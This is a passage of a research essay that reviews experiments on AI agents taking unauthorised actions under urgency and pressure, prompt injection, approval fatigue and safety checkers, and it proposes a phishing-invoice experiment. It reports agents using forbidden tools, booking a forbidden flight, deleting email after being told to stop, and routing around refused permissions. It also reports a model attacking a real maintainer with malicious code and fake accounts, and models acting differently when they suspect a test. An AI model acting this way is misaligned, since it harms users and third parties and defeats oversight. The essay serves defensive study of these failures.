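Boots varied a single social cue more carefully, though the cue was commitment rather than urgency. In his 1,260 simulated episodes, an agent running the small model Qwen3-4B prepared a briefing about an event or a resource with help from other agents, and the user had not approved the briefing's release. In the main comparison, the agent first agreed only to prepare the briefing with sources and have the evidence reviewed. Another agent later proposed releasing the briefing externally and, in one version of the message, also cited the earlier agreement.

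The appeal raised the rate of unauthorised requests from 43.3% to 96.7%. Of the 60 matched pairs, 32 changed from a permitted outcome to an unauthorised request when the appeal was present, and none changed the other way. In all of these episodes, the agent's conclusions about the facts were correct, and its only error was in what it asked to do. An agent could likewise read the timber invoice correctly and still pay it without permission.

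The result is harder to interpret as an effect of commitment because the control message replaced the appeal with an invitation to "review the proposed follow-up on its merits", which may have prompted some caution. If so, the gap between the versions combines the harm of the appeal with the benefit of the invitation.

All 60 agents with no earlier agreement made unauthorised requests. Agreeing to limited terms seems to have restrained the agent, perhaps because the terms stayed in its context window, and the appeal then undid nearly all of that restraint. This differs from the human "foot in the door" effect, where granting a small favour makes people more willing to grant a larger one. Boots cautions that the conditions without an agreement also differed in other ways, so they can't settle the question.

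His tests of authority found no effect. In the test of permissions described earlier, the failure rate was already 100% without any claim of authority. In the other test, Qwen3-4B never marked an unsupported claim as verified, even when another agent claimed to be the verification coordinator.

The tests of defences give more direct evidence of a missing check. Under attack, the agent made unauthorised requests in 47.5% of episodes. The rate rose to 76.25% when the agent was also told where each report had come from. It fell to 15% when trusted software supplied checks of the evidence and instructions to compare each action with what the user had allowed. The agent completed all 80 legitimate tasks in each condition, so the lower rate did not come from refusing everything. The attackers could still try to persuade the agent, but most of the attacks that had worked failed once the check was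 added.

None of these comparisons varied urgency. They show that a sentence can change what a model does without adding facts or permissions, which makes it more plausible that urgent wording could too. But Boots used one small model with its reasoning turned off, and the effect of one kind of sentence is weak evidence of the size, or even the direction, of the effect of another kind.

### Goals that the rules block

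A deadline can also matter because it is true. Jiang and Tang adapted tasks in travel planning, web browsing and tool use, and added a medical scenario, so that the agent's rules stood in the way of its goal. They compared these "high-pressure" tasks with ordinary ones. The table gives the average share of applicable rules that agents followed and the share of tasks they completed:

| Model | Rules followed, low → high pressure | Tasks completed, low → high pressure |
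|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% → 55% | 61% → 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 47% | 66% → 59% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% → 40% | 48% → 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% → 33% | 12% → 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% → 32% | 13% → 9% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that agents sacrifice safety to reach their goals. GPT-4o fits this description, since it broke more rules and completed more tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro broke even more rules and completed fewer. The measure of completion also makes a trade-off hard to see, because it counted opposite responses to pressure as successes. On tasks that were impossible within the rules, an agent could succeed either by breaking a rule to reach the goal or by refusing with a good explanation.

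One of their examples does separate urgent wording from a blocked goal. An agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and tried several alternatives. It then wrote that "given the urgency" it had to make an exception, and booked a flight. When the researchers removed the urgent language but kept the deadline and the rule, the agent apologised and refused.

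Of these studies, this comparison comes closest to varying urgency alone in an agent that uses tools. It suggests that wording can change what an agent does when it already faces a conflict. But it is a single example, and Jiang and Tang do not report how often the two versions ended differently. One pair could differ by chance, because two runs of the same task can have different outcomes.

Jiang and Tang also tried hiding the urgent messages and tool failures from the part of the agent that makes plans. If those signals caused the rule-breaking, most of it should have gone away. The drop in rules followed shrank from 22 points to about 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 17 to 15 for GPT-4o. Jiang and Tang take this as confirmation that agents break rules because they perceive pressure. The GPT-4o figures point more towards the tasks themselves, which were harder to complete within the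 rules with or without urgent messages.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tested time pressure on a much larger scale. In each of 979 scenarios, an agent had a job to do and two tools that could do it. One was safe. The other was dangerous, and the instructions explicitly forbade it and described the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, which the agent could not fix. If the agent did not turn to the forbidden tool, it received up to 12 increasingly insistent messages about time, money or one of four other kinds of pressure. The researchers counted the share of scenarios in which it used the forbidden tool at any point:

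| Model | No pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 82% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.4% |

The rise is large, but time pressure may not have caused it. The other five kinds of pressure produced similar averages, between 42.8% and 49.0%, even though they used messages as different as offers of more influence and claims that nobody was watching closely. The most likely cause is therefore something they have in common. In every case, the pressure came after the safe tool had failed and escalated from automated notices to messages from senior executives.

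The messages about time also mixed several factors: the deadline, the consequences of delay, the urgency of the task, extra resources and closer monitoring. The deadlines ranged from more than six months to less than an hour.

Agents under pressure also had more opportunities to misbehave. Without pressure, an agent had up to 12 turns. With it, the 12 messages brought up to 12 further turns each, for a maximum of 156. Suppose that the messages had no effect at all, but that after each one the agent had a small chance, p, of trying the forbidden tool anyway. To get from 18.6% to 46.4%, p would have to satisfy

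1 − (1 − 0.186)(1 − p)¹² = 0.464

which gives a p of about 3.4%. Repetition alone could therefore produce the whole average increase.

It can't explain every model's results, though. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in about 4% of scenarios before any pressure and in roughly another 27% right after the first message. Across the 12 models, the first message triggered more failures than any later one, although it was the mildest. Later messages reached only the agents that hadn't yet failed, so this doesn't show that stronger pressure works less well. Something in the first message mattered, but it may have been simply that it showed someone still wanted the job done. Sehwag and colleagues would have needed to include a neutral message, such as a request to continue, to test this.

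The models understood the rule. When the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the dangerous tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name, while leaving the warnings in place, raised the average rate across all kinds of pressure from 46.9% to 64.2%. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, and the tool's name mattered far more than the kind of pressure. The models were evidently responding to surface wording as well as to the consequences they had read about.

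### Imitation, trade-off or missing check

Many attacks on agents succeed because a check is missing. This is why Pinchy sent out the customer list, why browser agents completed an unsafe form with no lure on the page, and why Qwen3-4B asked for an unapproved release regardless of who was asking. In such cases, people would blame urgent wording for failures that would have happened without it. Many reports of agents "falling for urgency" could be making this mistake, since an attacker who always writes urgent emails never sees whether a calm one would have worked.

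But a missing check can't explain a difference between two matched messages, such as the nine-point rise with scarcity in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues. Imitation is a reasonable explanation, but it can fit almost any result. A model that learned from people who hurry to meet deadlines would comply more, and one that learned from warnings about urgent emails would do what GPT-5.4 did with urgent phishing. Francia and colleagues found people about evenly divided on urgency, so resembling people doesn't determine whether urgency makes a model comply more or less.

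Imitation would be a more convincing explanation if it predicted when urgency works. Raywood-Burke's participants responded more to an email about pay when it was urgent, but less to a survey when it was urgent. If agents showed the same reversal on emails that differed only in the urgent sentence, learned associations would be a good explanation. None of the benchmarks here makes that comparison.

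Gupta and colleagues weakened the activations inside a model that went with a high predicted load. A similar experiment could look for activations that distinguish urgent messages from calm ones with the same content. If weakening those activations made an agent check the timber supplier's account more often in response to the same email, the model's internal representation of urgency would be part of the reason it had checked less often before. This would not show that the model felt hurried, or where the representation came from, though learning from human text is the obvious candidate.

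The agents in *PropensityBench* best fit a goal trade-off, because they could state the rule but broke it once the permitted route had failed. The flight to Tokyo also fits. Most phishing emails don't create a conflict between goals, because an agent can usually make the phone call and then pay. Varonis's agent could have checked with Dan and still helped with the production problem a few minutes later.

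But an attacker can create the conflict deliberately by setting a deadline that leaves no time for the check. If the timber email arrives at 11:58, both the agent and the clerk must either miss the deadline or break the rule, even though only the clerk is short of time to think.

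## Where the comparison fails, and which human remedies fail with it

The clerk who opens the timber email at 11:58 may be on her eightieth invoice and worried about a meeting with her manager. An AI agent doing the same job can't be tired or worried. Companies developed their phishing defences for people, so whether a defence also works for agents depends on how agents differ from people.

### How agents differ from employees

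A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it works. So if each email starts a fresh session, the same model reads the first email of the day and the thousandth. But mistakes can accumulate within a session. If an agent wrongly concludes from one email that the timber supplier has changed banks, that conclusion stays in its context window when it reads the next forty.

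Stored memory can also carry a mistake into later sessions. In a scenario built for *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an agent recommended a malicious software package after an attacker had planted false material in its document store. A night's sleep may restore the clerk's judgement, but restarting the agent doesn't help if it loads the same false material again.

Copies of a model also share weaknesses in a way that employees don't. Even a very convincing phishing email fools only some of a company's staff, but one that fools an agent may fool every copy with the same instructions. Some attacks work on more than one model. Li and colleagues' nine attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time on every model they tried, though these included older models such as GPT-4o.

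In newer results, attacks don't always carry over from one model to another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 72 prompt injections that an outside firm had tuned against one Claude model. Without extra safeguards, they succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models, but 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Differences between employees can also protect a company, because one suspicious person can warn the others. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent 19 simulated phishing emails to staff at a financial technology firm. They compared when people clicked and when they reported, for each email in each training group. In 36% to 55% of cases, someone reported the email before anyone clicked. An office staffed by copies of one agent would probably get fewer such warnings, though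 the agent's developer could correct every copy at once.

Agents are also much easier to check than people. Software can show an agent the same email three times, with no memory of its earlier answers, and take the majority verdict. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict is wrong about 10% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the agent misjudges the same emails every time.

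Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model label 20 software tools ten times each by what they could do. The model labelled the ten clear cases the same way every time, but its label for the type of action varied for five of the ten difficult ones. Disagreement between repeated labels can therefore identify hard cases. The model's own confidence was less useful. Across a larger set of 120 tools, its main label differed from the human one for 12, but its confidence fell below the threshold for human review for only three.

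An agent may inspect links well and still know little about the people it works with. The agent that Varonis tested investigated a suspicious timesheet application but sent a customer list to an impostor using the name Dan. A human colleague might have known that Dan never works from home, or that he always phones about customer data. An agent might learn such things from years of correspondence, but many people would refuse to give it access. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions, and 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

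Indirect prompt injection has no close human counterpart. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, a hidden note in a CV changed how an agent ranked job candidates. Training staff to recognise fraud doesn't address this, so agents need a separate defence.

### Training

Large controlled trials have found that phishing training, as companies usually deliver it, does little. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, which sent ten different emails to over 19,500 employees. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees who clicked saw a training page in four of the groups and only an error page in the control group. The training was either static or interactive, and either general or specific to the email.

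The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of employees clicked on a fake Outlook password reset, and about 30% clicked on a fake vacation policy. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did not do significantly better than those who had taken it longer ago.

Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who hadn't, but people who finish such lessons may be more careful anyway.

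Rozema and Davis also found no significant effect of training on clicks (p = .45) in a randomised trial with 12,511 employees, but only 462 of them were in the untrained group. If about 10% of employees click, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 3 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one Ho and colleagues found. In the 15-month trial in *Phishing in Organizations*, training after a click did not make employees more resilient and may have made some of them more susceptible.

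Companies that sell training report much better results. Based on 42 million simulated phishing emails, KnowBe4 (2026) says that susceptibility falls by 79% after a year. But click rates can also fall because later emails are easier to recognise or because frequent clickers leave. Only a comparison with untrained employees who receive the same emails can show how much of the fall comes from training.

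The content of the training page may matter. In Hydari and colleagues' university data, employees who clicked were less likely to click again if the page appealed to emotion or urged them to report suspicious emails. Pages that pointed out the clues in the email did slightly worse. But each page accompanied only one of 17 emails, so the page's effect is hard to separate from the email's.

An agent won't close a training page after ten seconds, but it retains a lesson only if someone adds it to the model's parameters, instructions or stored memory. Anthropic tried something similar with the checker in its coding agent, Claude Code, which is a second model that reviews the agent's actions before they run. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the checker.

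On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved checker caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but it let through about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Most of the improvement came from giving the checker more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Similarly, the furniture maker might gain more from giving its agent a list of suppliers' verified bank accounts than from teaching it about invoice fraud.

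### Reminders when deciding

There is better evidence for reminders. A one-line warning made people more accurate in Lu and colleagues' memory-load experiment, and *Phishing in Organizations* reports that warnings attached to emails worked well in a real company. According to Ho and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that trained employees did no better than those who only received emails warning of the consequences of failing future tests. This suggests that training works mainly by reminding people that phishing exists.

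A developer can put such a reminder in an agent's standing instructions, so it applies to every email. But a permanent reminder can make the agent too suspicious. In Litvak's tests, agents instructed to put security first caught most of the phishing but also blocked more than half of the genuine emails.

A warning triggered by something in the material is more selective. In Claude Code, a separate scan looks for injected instructions in web pages and files, and adds a warning to the model's context when it finds something suspicious. This resembles a banner on a suspicious email. The scan would not help with Dan's request, which contained no instructions aimed at a machine.

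### Delays and lighter workloads

Making employees wait an hour before paying into a new account might help, since people judge messages less accurately under a deadline. The wait could give them time to calm down, finish another task or mention the email to a colleague. But none of these field trials tested such a delay.

An agent that pauses for an hour resumes with the same parameters and the same text, so it is just as likely to pay as before. The delay helps only if the software uses it to add information or reasoning, and more reasoning has mixed effects on safety. To get new information, the agent could hold the timber payment for an hour and then check whether any colleagues have reported the email.

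There is little experimental evidence that a lighter workload protects people from phishing. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a smaller context that contains only what the current decision needs.

Salerno and colleagues describe a design by Kravchenko and colleagues that also keeps untrusted material separate. A temporary branch of the agent reads the material and returns its findings in a fixed format. The software checks the format and discards the rest of the branch's work. For the timber email, the branch might return a supplier's name, an amount and an account number. The main agent would never see the sixty other emails or any instructions hidden in them.

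The separation would stop an injection but not ordinary phishing, because a fraudster's account number is still a valid account number. It could even make phishing harder to detect if the fixed format left out the sender's address. The main agent would still need to compare the account number with one from a source the attacker does not control.

### Confirmation outside the model

When the clerk phones the timber merchant, she gets information that didn't come from the attacker, though none of the field trials measured how much fraud such calls prevent. Telling an agent to make the same check doesn't guarantee that it will. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop.

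Software outside the model can enforce the rule. The furniture maker's payment system could reject any account not on its verified list, whatever the agent had read or concluded. Staff would add an account only after calling the supplier. In Boots's tests, trusted checks of evidence and permissions similarly reduced unauthorised requests without blocking legitimate work.

Broader rules are harder to enforce because software has to recognise which actions they cover. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a model to sort the tools into types. In a simulation of rules that banned one type of action at a time, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the wrongful blocks to 7%.

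Agents may also find another way to reach a blocked goal. One of the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and he couldn't tell whether that route respected the limits he had set.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, copying a customer list to a shared folder may be harmless until the agent gives an outsider access to it. A check that looks at each step separately could allow both.

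### Asking a person to approve

Many agents ask their users to approve risky actions, which returns the decision to someone who may be overloaded. The user may also know less than if she had read the original email. Suppose the agent asks the clerk to approve "Pay timber supplier £4,800". The request looks routine and doesn't show the misspelt address that might have made her suspicious.

Approval requests often contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request lacked the information users needed to decide. For instance, a user who approves the short command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in that file to run.

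People also read requests less carefully when they are busy or have seen many of them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they decided, "I'm not going to read anything".

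Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. In a more informative experiment by Anthropic, a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

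Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who approved everything fastest. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, missing six of seven clearly dangerous commands is a poor result even for people with little at stake.

Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. The comparison doesn't include how many harmless commands the checker or the testers would have blocked, so it can't show which was better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. But the testers would have added little to the checker. They caught 137 of the 937 commands it blocked (15%) but only 6 of the 116 it missed (5%), so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked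 from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Asking users less often reduces the burden on them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic cut requests by 84% by letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. Sandboxing suits programming better than email, because a payment or a reply to Dan has to leave the sandbox to be useful.

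But fewer requests don't necessarily make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions by an agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. In a second, a model approved some of the actions and sent the rest to the user. A third group set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid four types of action. The groups blocked the following shares of the seven unrequested actions:

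| Method | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| User decides on everything | 18 | 60% |
| Model approves some actions | 10 | 54% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, while people who decided on everything approved 40% of the same seven actions. Part of the gap may exist because people who had forbidden an action never had to decide on it. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, so assignment was not fully random.

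Not every approval was a mistake, either. One unrequested action was calling the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the participants who decided on everything allowed it. Without that action, their approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. Eighteen requests may also be too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about long sessions.

### Noticing that an agent has been deceived

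Li and colleagues tested whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent AI users, and gave each one three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip or answering email. In every task, an attack had corrupted what the agent read, remembered or did. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

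Participants saw one of three kinds of warning. Among those who saw a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem and 2.7% correctly described the deception. The share who noticed a problem was 20% with a small reminder beside every response and 25% with an alert that interrupted participants when the agent's output was suspicious. Overall, 14.1% noticed a problem.

The paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables list 183, 60 and 60, and only the tables' numbers produce the overall figure of 14.1%. Another table counts 85 people (28%) as having noticed an attack, perhaps because it includes anyone who noticed one in any of their three tasks. Every participant faced attacks in every task, so the study can't show how often people would have called a sound agent's work questionable.

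Alerts helped much more in some tasks than in others:

| Task | Noticed with a notice at the start | Noticed with an interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Trip planning | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues think the alerts helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. People may spot a bad cover letter at a glance, but in the email task, the agent leaked information in an automatic reply and then deleted the evidence. However, if the 60 people who saw alerts were spread evenly across the tasks, each figure in the last column is based on about 20 people, so 15% is only three people.

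Participants' self-rated stress did not predict whether they noticed an attack. This is weak evidence against an effect of stress, because the tasks were not designed to be stressful. Many participants who saw the reminders or alerts but missed the attack trusted the agent more afterward. One said the alerts had improved their "overall sense of safety".

Approval might work better if people made fewer decisions and had better evidence for each one. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual actions, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. For the timber invoice, the payment software could show the clerk the sender's full address and the supplier's old and new account numbers, taken from the email and the company's records rather than from the agent's summary. It could then hold the payment until she had recorded the phone call.

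## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

A payment hold in the software would stop the timber fraud regardless of why the agent tried to pay. Other remedies, such as a shorter context or more room to reason, work only if they address the cause. None of the experiments described so far identifies that cause, because most varied one condition alone or changed several together. The experiment proposed below would vary four conditions independently.

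### The proposed experiment

An email agent handles invoices for a company like the furniture maker. In each run, one email asks it to pay a supplier through a new bank account, and the company's rules require a call to the number on file first. Half of these requests are fraudulent and half are genuine. A tool simulates the call, in which the supplier confirms a genuine request or denies a fraudulent one. The researchers vary:

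- the wording of the email, which asks for payment "urgently, today" or "in your next payment run"
- the reasoning budget, which is 300 or 8,000 tokens before each action
- the competing material, which is 5 or 60 other emails about payments to other suppliers
- the safe route, meaning that the supplier either answers the phone within minutes or can't be reached until tomorrow

This gives 16 combinations. In all of them, the user has told the agent to clear the invoices by the end of the day, so the rule and the task can conflict only when nobody answers the phone.

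The other details should stay as constant as possible. The larger set of emails should contain the smaller one, with the payment request at the same relative position, as in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues. The agent's standing instructions should also stay the same, since Litvak found that instructions chosen to weaken email agents could push their failure rate above 97%. The researchers also need to confirm that an agent with a budget of 8,000 tokens often uses more than 300, because otherwise the smaller budget would not restrict it.

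Each request should appear in a genuine and a fraudulent version with the same text. In the payment experiment, the genuine version would come from the supplier's usual address and the fraudulent one from an address with one letter changed. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used similar pairs in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to study when models decide to act. They asked models whether it was wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room, and then in a dangerously wet one. To answer both questions correctly, a model has to consider the state of the room as well as know what a humidifier does.

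Without such pairs, urgency and fraud are easy to confuse. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, created 146 workplace emails and matched the phishing and legitimate ones by scenario and tone. Even so, 62% of the phishing emails contained urgent language, compared with 10% of the legitimate ones. A judge who flagged only the urgent emails would be right 77% of the time. The 30 people who judged the set were right 82% of the time, so an agent using this rule could nearly match them without checking any addresses.

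### Scoring judgement and action

The researchers would score the agent's assessment of an email separately from its action. Just before the agent acts, the software would copy the session and ask the copy to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the email is to be fraudulent. Using a copy keeps the question about fraud out of the working agent's context. The researchers would count ratings above 50 as flags when calculating sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c).

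For half of the copies, the question should be how likely the email is to be genuine. Dong and colleagues asked some of their questions in reverse and found that, in 4 of 16 models, an apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for answering "No". (They count acting as the response, so a positive c in their paper means reluctance. Here, a higher c means more trust.)

Ratings also help check the assumption behind d′ that suspicion varies as much among phishing emails as among genuine ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that each confidence level works as a separate criterion, so a single set of ratings shows how hits and false alarms change together. Suppose suspicion averages 1.5 units higher for phishing emails than for genuine ones, but also varies 1.25 times as much. A judge who flags everything more than 0.5 units above the genuine average has a d′ of 1.3. Moving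 the cut-off to 1.5 units raises d′ to 1.5, even though the evidence is the same.

The researchers would log whether the agent called the supplier, whether it tried to pay before getting confirmation, and whether the payment went through. Boots also scored requests separately from completed actions, so that attempts stopped by a software block would still be counted. Some runs should also contain ordinary invoices that the agent may pay without calling, to show whether a cautious agent still does its job.

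In one of Boots's control conditions, the agent looked safe by one measure because it made unauthorised requests in only 4 of 60 episodes. But it never ordered the research and checks that its task required, and in 38 episodes it marked unsupported claims as verified.

### What each explanation predicts

An error here means an attempt to pay a fraudulent request without confirmation. The last two rows cover combinations of explanations.

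| Explanation | Expected pattern | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity limit | Errors increase with competing material, whether the wording is urgent or calm | Errors are as common with 60 other emails as with 5 |
| Cut-short computation | Errors increase when the real budget shrinks, but not when the email merely states a deadline | Errors are as common with 300 tokens as with 8,000 |
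| Learned imitation | Urgent wording changes the error rate even with an ample budget and few other emails | Urgent and calm emails produce the same error rate |
| Goal trade-off | Errors decrease when a safe route finishes the task | Errors are as common when the supplier answers as when it can't be reached |
| Absent check | The agent complies at a high rate and rarely calls, in all 16 combinations | The agent often calls before paying in some combinations |
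| Capacity limit and cut-short computation | Competing material does most of its harm when the budget is small | Competing material does equal harm at both budgets |
| Learned imitation and goal trade-off | Urgent wording does most of its harm when the supplier can't be reached | Urgent wording does equal harm when the supplier answers |

The ratings would help separate explanations that predict similar payments. An agent that missed the altered address because of crowding or too little reasoning should also be worse at telling fraudulent requests from genuine ones when asked. An agent making a goal trade-off should rate the email as suspicious and pay anyway. Imitation could shift the agent's criterion, making it more or less trusting of every urgent email.

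Some of these results would be less decisive than the table suggests. If 60 emails make no difference, the agent may still reach a capacity limit at 600. If urgent wording affects the agent's judgments, that could be rational, because urgency is often a sign of fraud outside the laboratory and the agent can't know that it isn't one in this experiment.

If the agent pays almost every fraudster, the researchers could rerun the experiment with a stronger instruction to call, since other weaknesses may appear once the agent checks some of the time.

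### How many runs it would take

Suppose urgent wording raises the error rate from 20% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need, for each kind of wording,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

independent trials. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the outcomes vary by chance. With only 60 trials for each kind of wording, as many as Boots ran per condition, an unpaired comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to about 43% and would usually miss a rise to 30%. Boots chose his numbers to suit the available computing power, and the effect he found was much larger.

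Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, because an email that fools an agent once will probably fool it again. If each scenario runs m times and the correlation between its runs is ρ, the experiment needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many runs as it would if they were independent. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so an experiment that would need 290 independent trials needs about 1,600 runs over 160 scenarios. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible because, at an error rate of 25%, it implies that two runs of a scenario have the same outcome about 81% of the time, which is within the range of 65% to 94% that Jia and colleagues found in their tests of prompt injection.

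| Runs per scenario | Scenarios needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 2 | 218 | 435 |
| 10 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 147 | 14,600 |

These numbers are for each side of a comparison. Ten runs of one email give less information than two independent trials, so researchers with a limited budget should write more emails before they repeat any. The analysis also has to treat the scenario as the unit, as Boots did by resampling whole blocks of matched episodes instead of single episodes.

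Varying all four conditions at once takes fewer runs than testing each one separately, because every run contributes to all four main comparisons. About 3,200 runs with fraudulent requests, or 200 for each of the 16 combinations, would be enough for these comparisons. A similar number with genuine requests would measure false alarms.

Testing the combined explanations takes more runs. If urgency raises the error rate from 20% to 30% when the supplier can't be reached, and has no effect when the supplier can be reached, the researchers have to detect the difference between these two effects. With the same correlation, that takes about 3,000 runs in each of four groups, or 12,000 in total.

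Testing each scenario with both kinds of wording would reduce these numbers. If urgency affected every scenario equally, about 15 scenarios would be enough for the simple comparison. But if urgency affects agents as unevenly as it affected Raywood-Burke's participants, 160 would be safer.

### Why not ask the agent?

An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence, although reading it would be much cheaper than running the agent 12,000 times. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), shows why. It examined an incident from that July in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project during a cybersecurity test. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it described the people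 it was targeting as simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person. With more of this information, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked just as often as before. Even when the summary contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

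If the model attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, evidence against that belief should have reduced the attacks. That belief therefore seems to have been at most part of the real reason. Also, all the clearly invalid justifications the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files.

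Written reasoning can also leave out what matters. Among the models that attacked, the share of attacking runs with any explicit reasoning about harm to real people ranged from 11% to 57%. An agent that pays the timber fraudster may likewise never mention the deadline that changed its decision, or it may write "given the urgency" when it would also have paid after a calm email. Written reasoning is still useful for suggesting what to vary in an experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on it heavily and say they could not have understood the incident without it.

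These results also make the ratings in the proposed experiment harder to interpret. An agent that rates an email as fraudulent and pays anyway may be trading safety for a finished task, or its training may have affected how it answers questions more than how it acts during long tasks. The AISI team suggests the second as a possible explanation for Mythos 5's behavior. If the agent is trading safety for a finished task, the gap between its ratings and its payments should shrink when the supplier answers the phone.

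### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects that the inbox is fake. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions that could have opposite effects. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if real people could be hurt, but one that thinks someone is testing its conduct may be unusually careful.

They looked for both in a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, but it identified the purpose correctly 45% of the time when asked afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Later Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to suspect a test, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was due to this suspicion. An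 earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), had also examined whether models distinguish tests from real use unprompted and whether they can do so at all.

Counting how often a model suspects it is being tested doesn't show how that suspicion changes its behaviour. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for the newer Mythos 5.2. Reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal states concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The post objects that Anthropic gives little indication of the size or direction of the changes.

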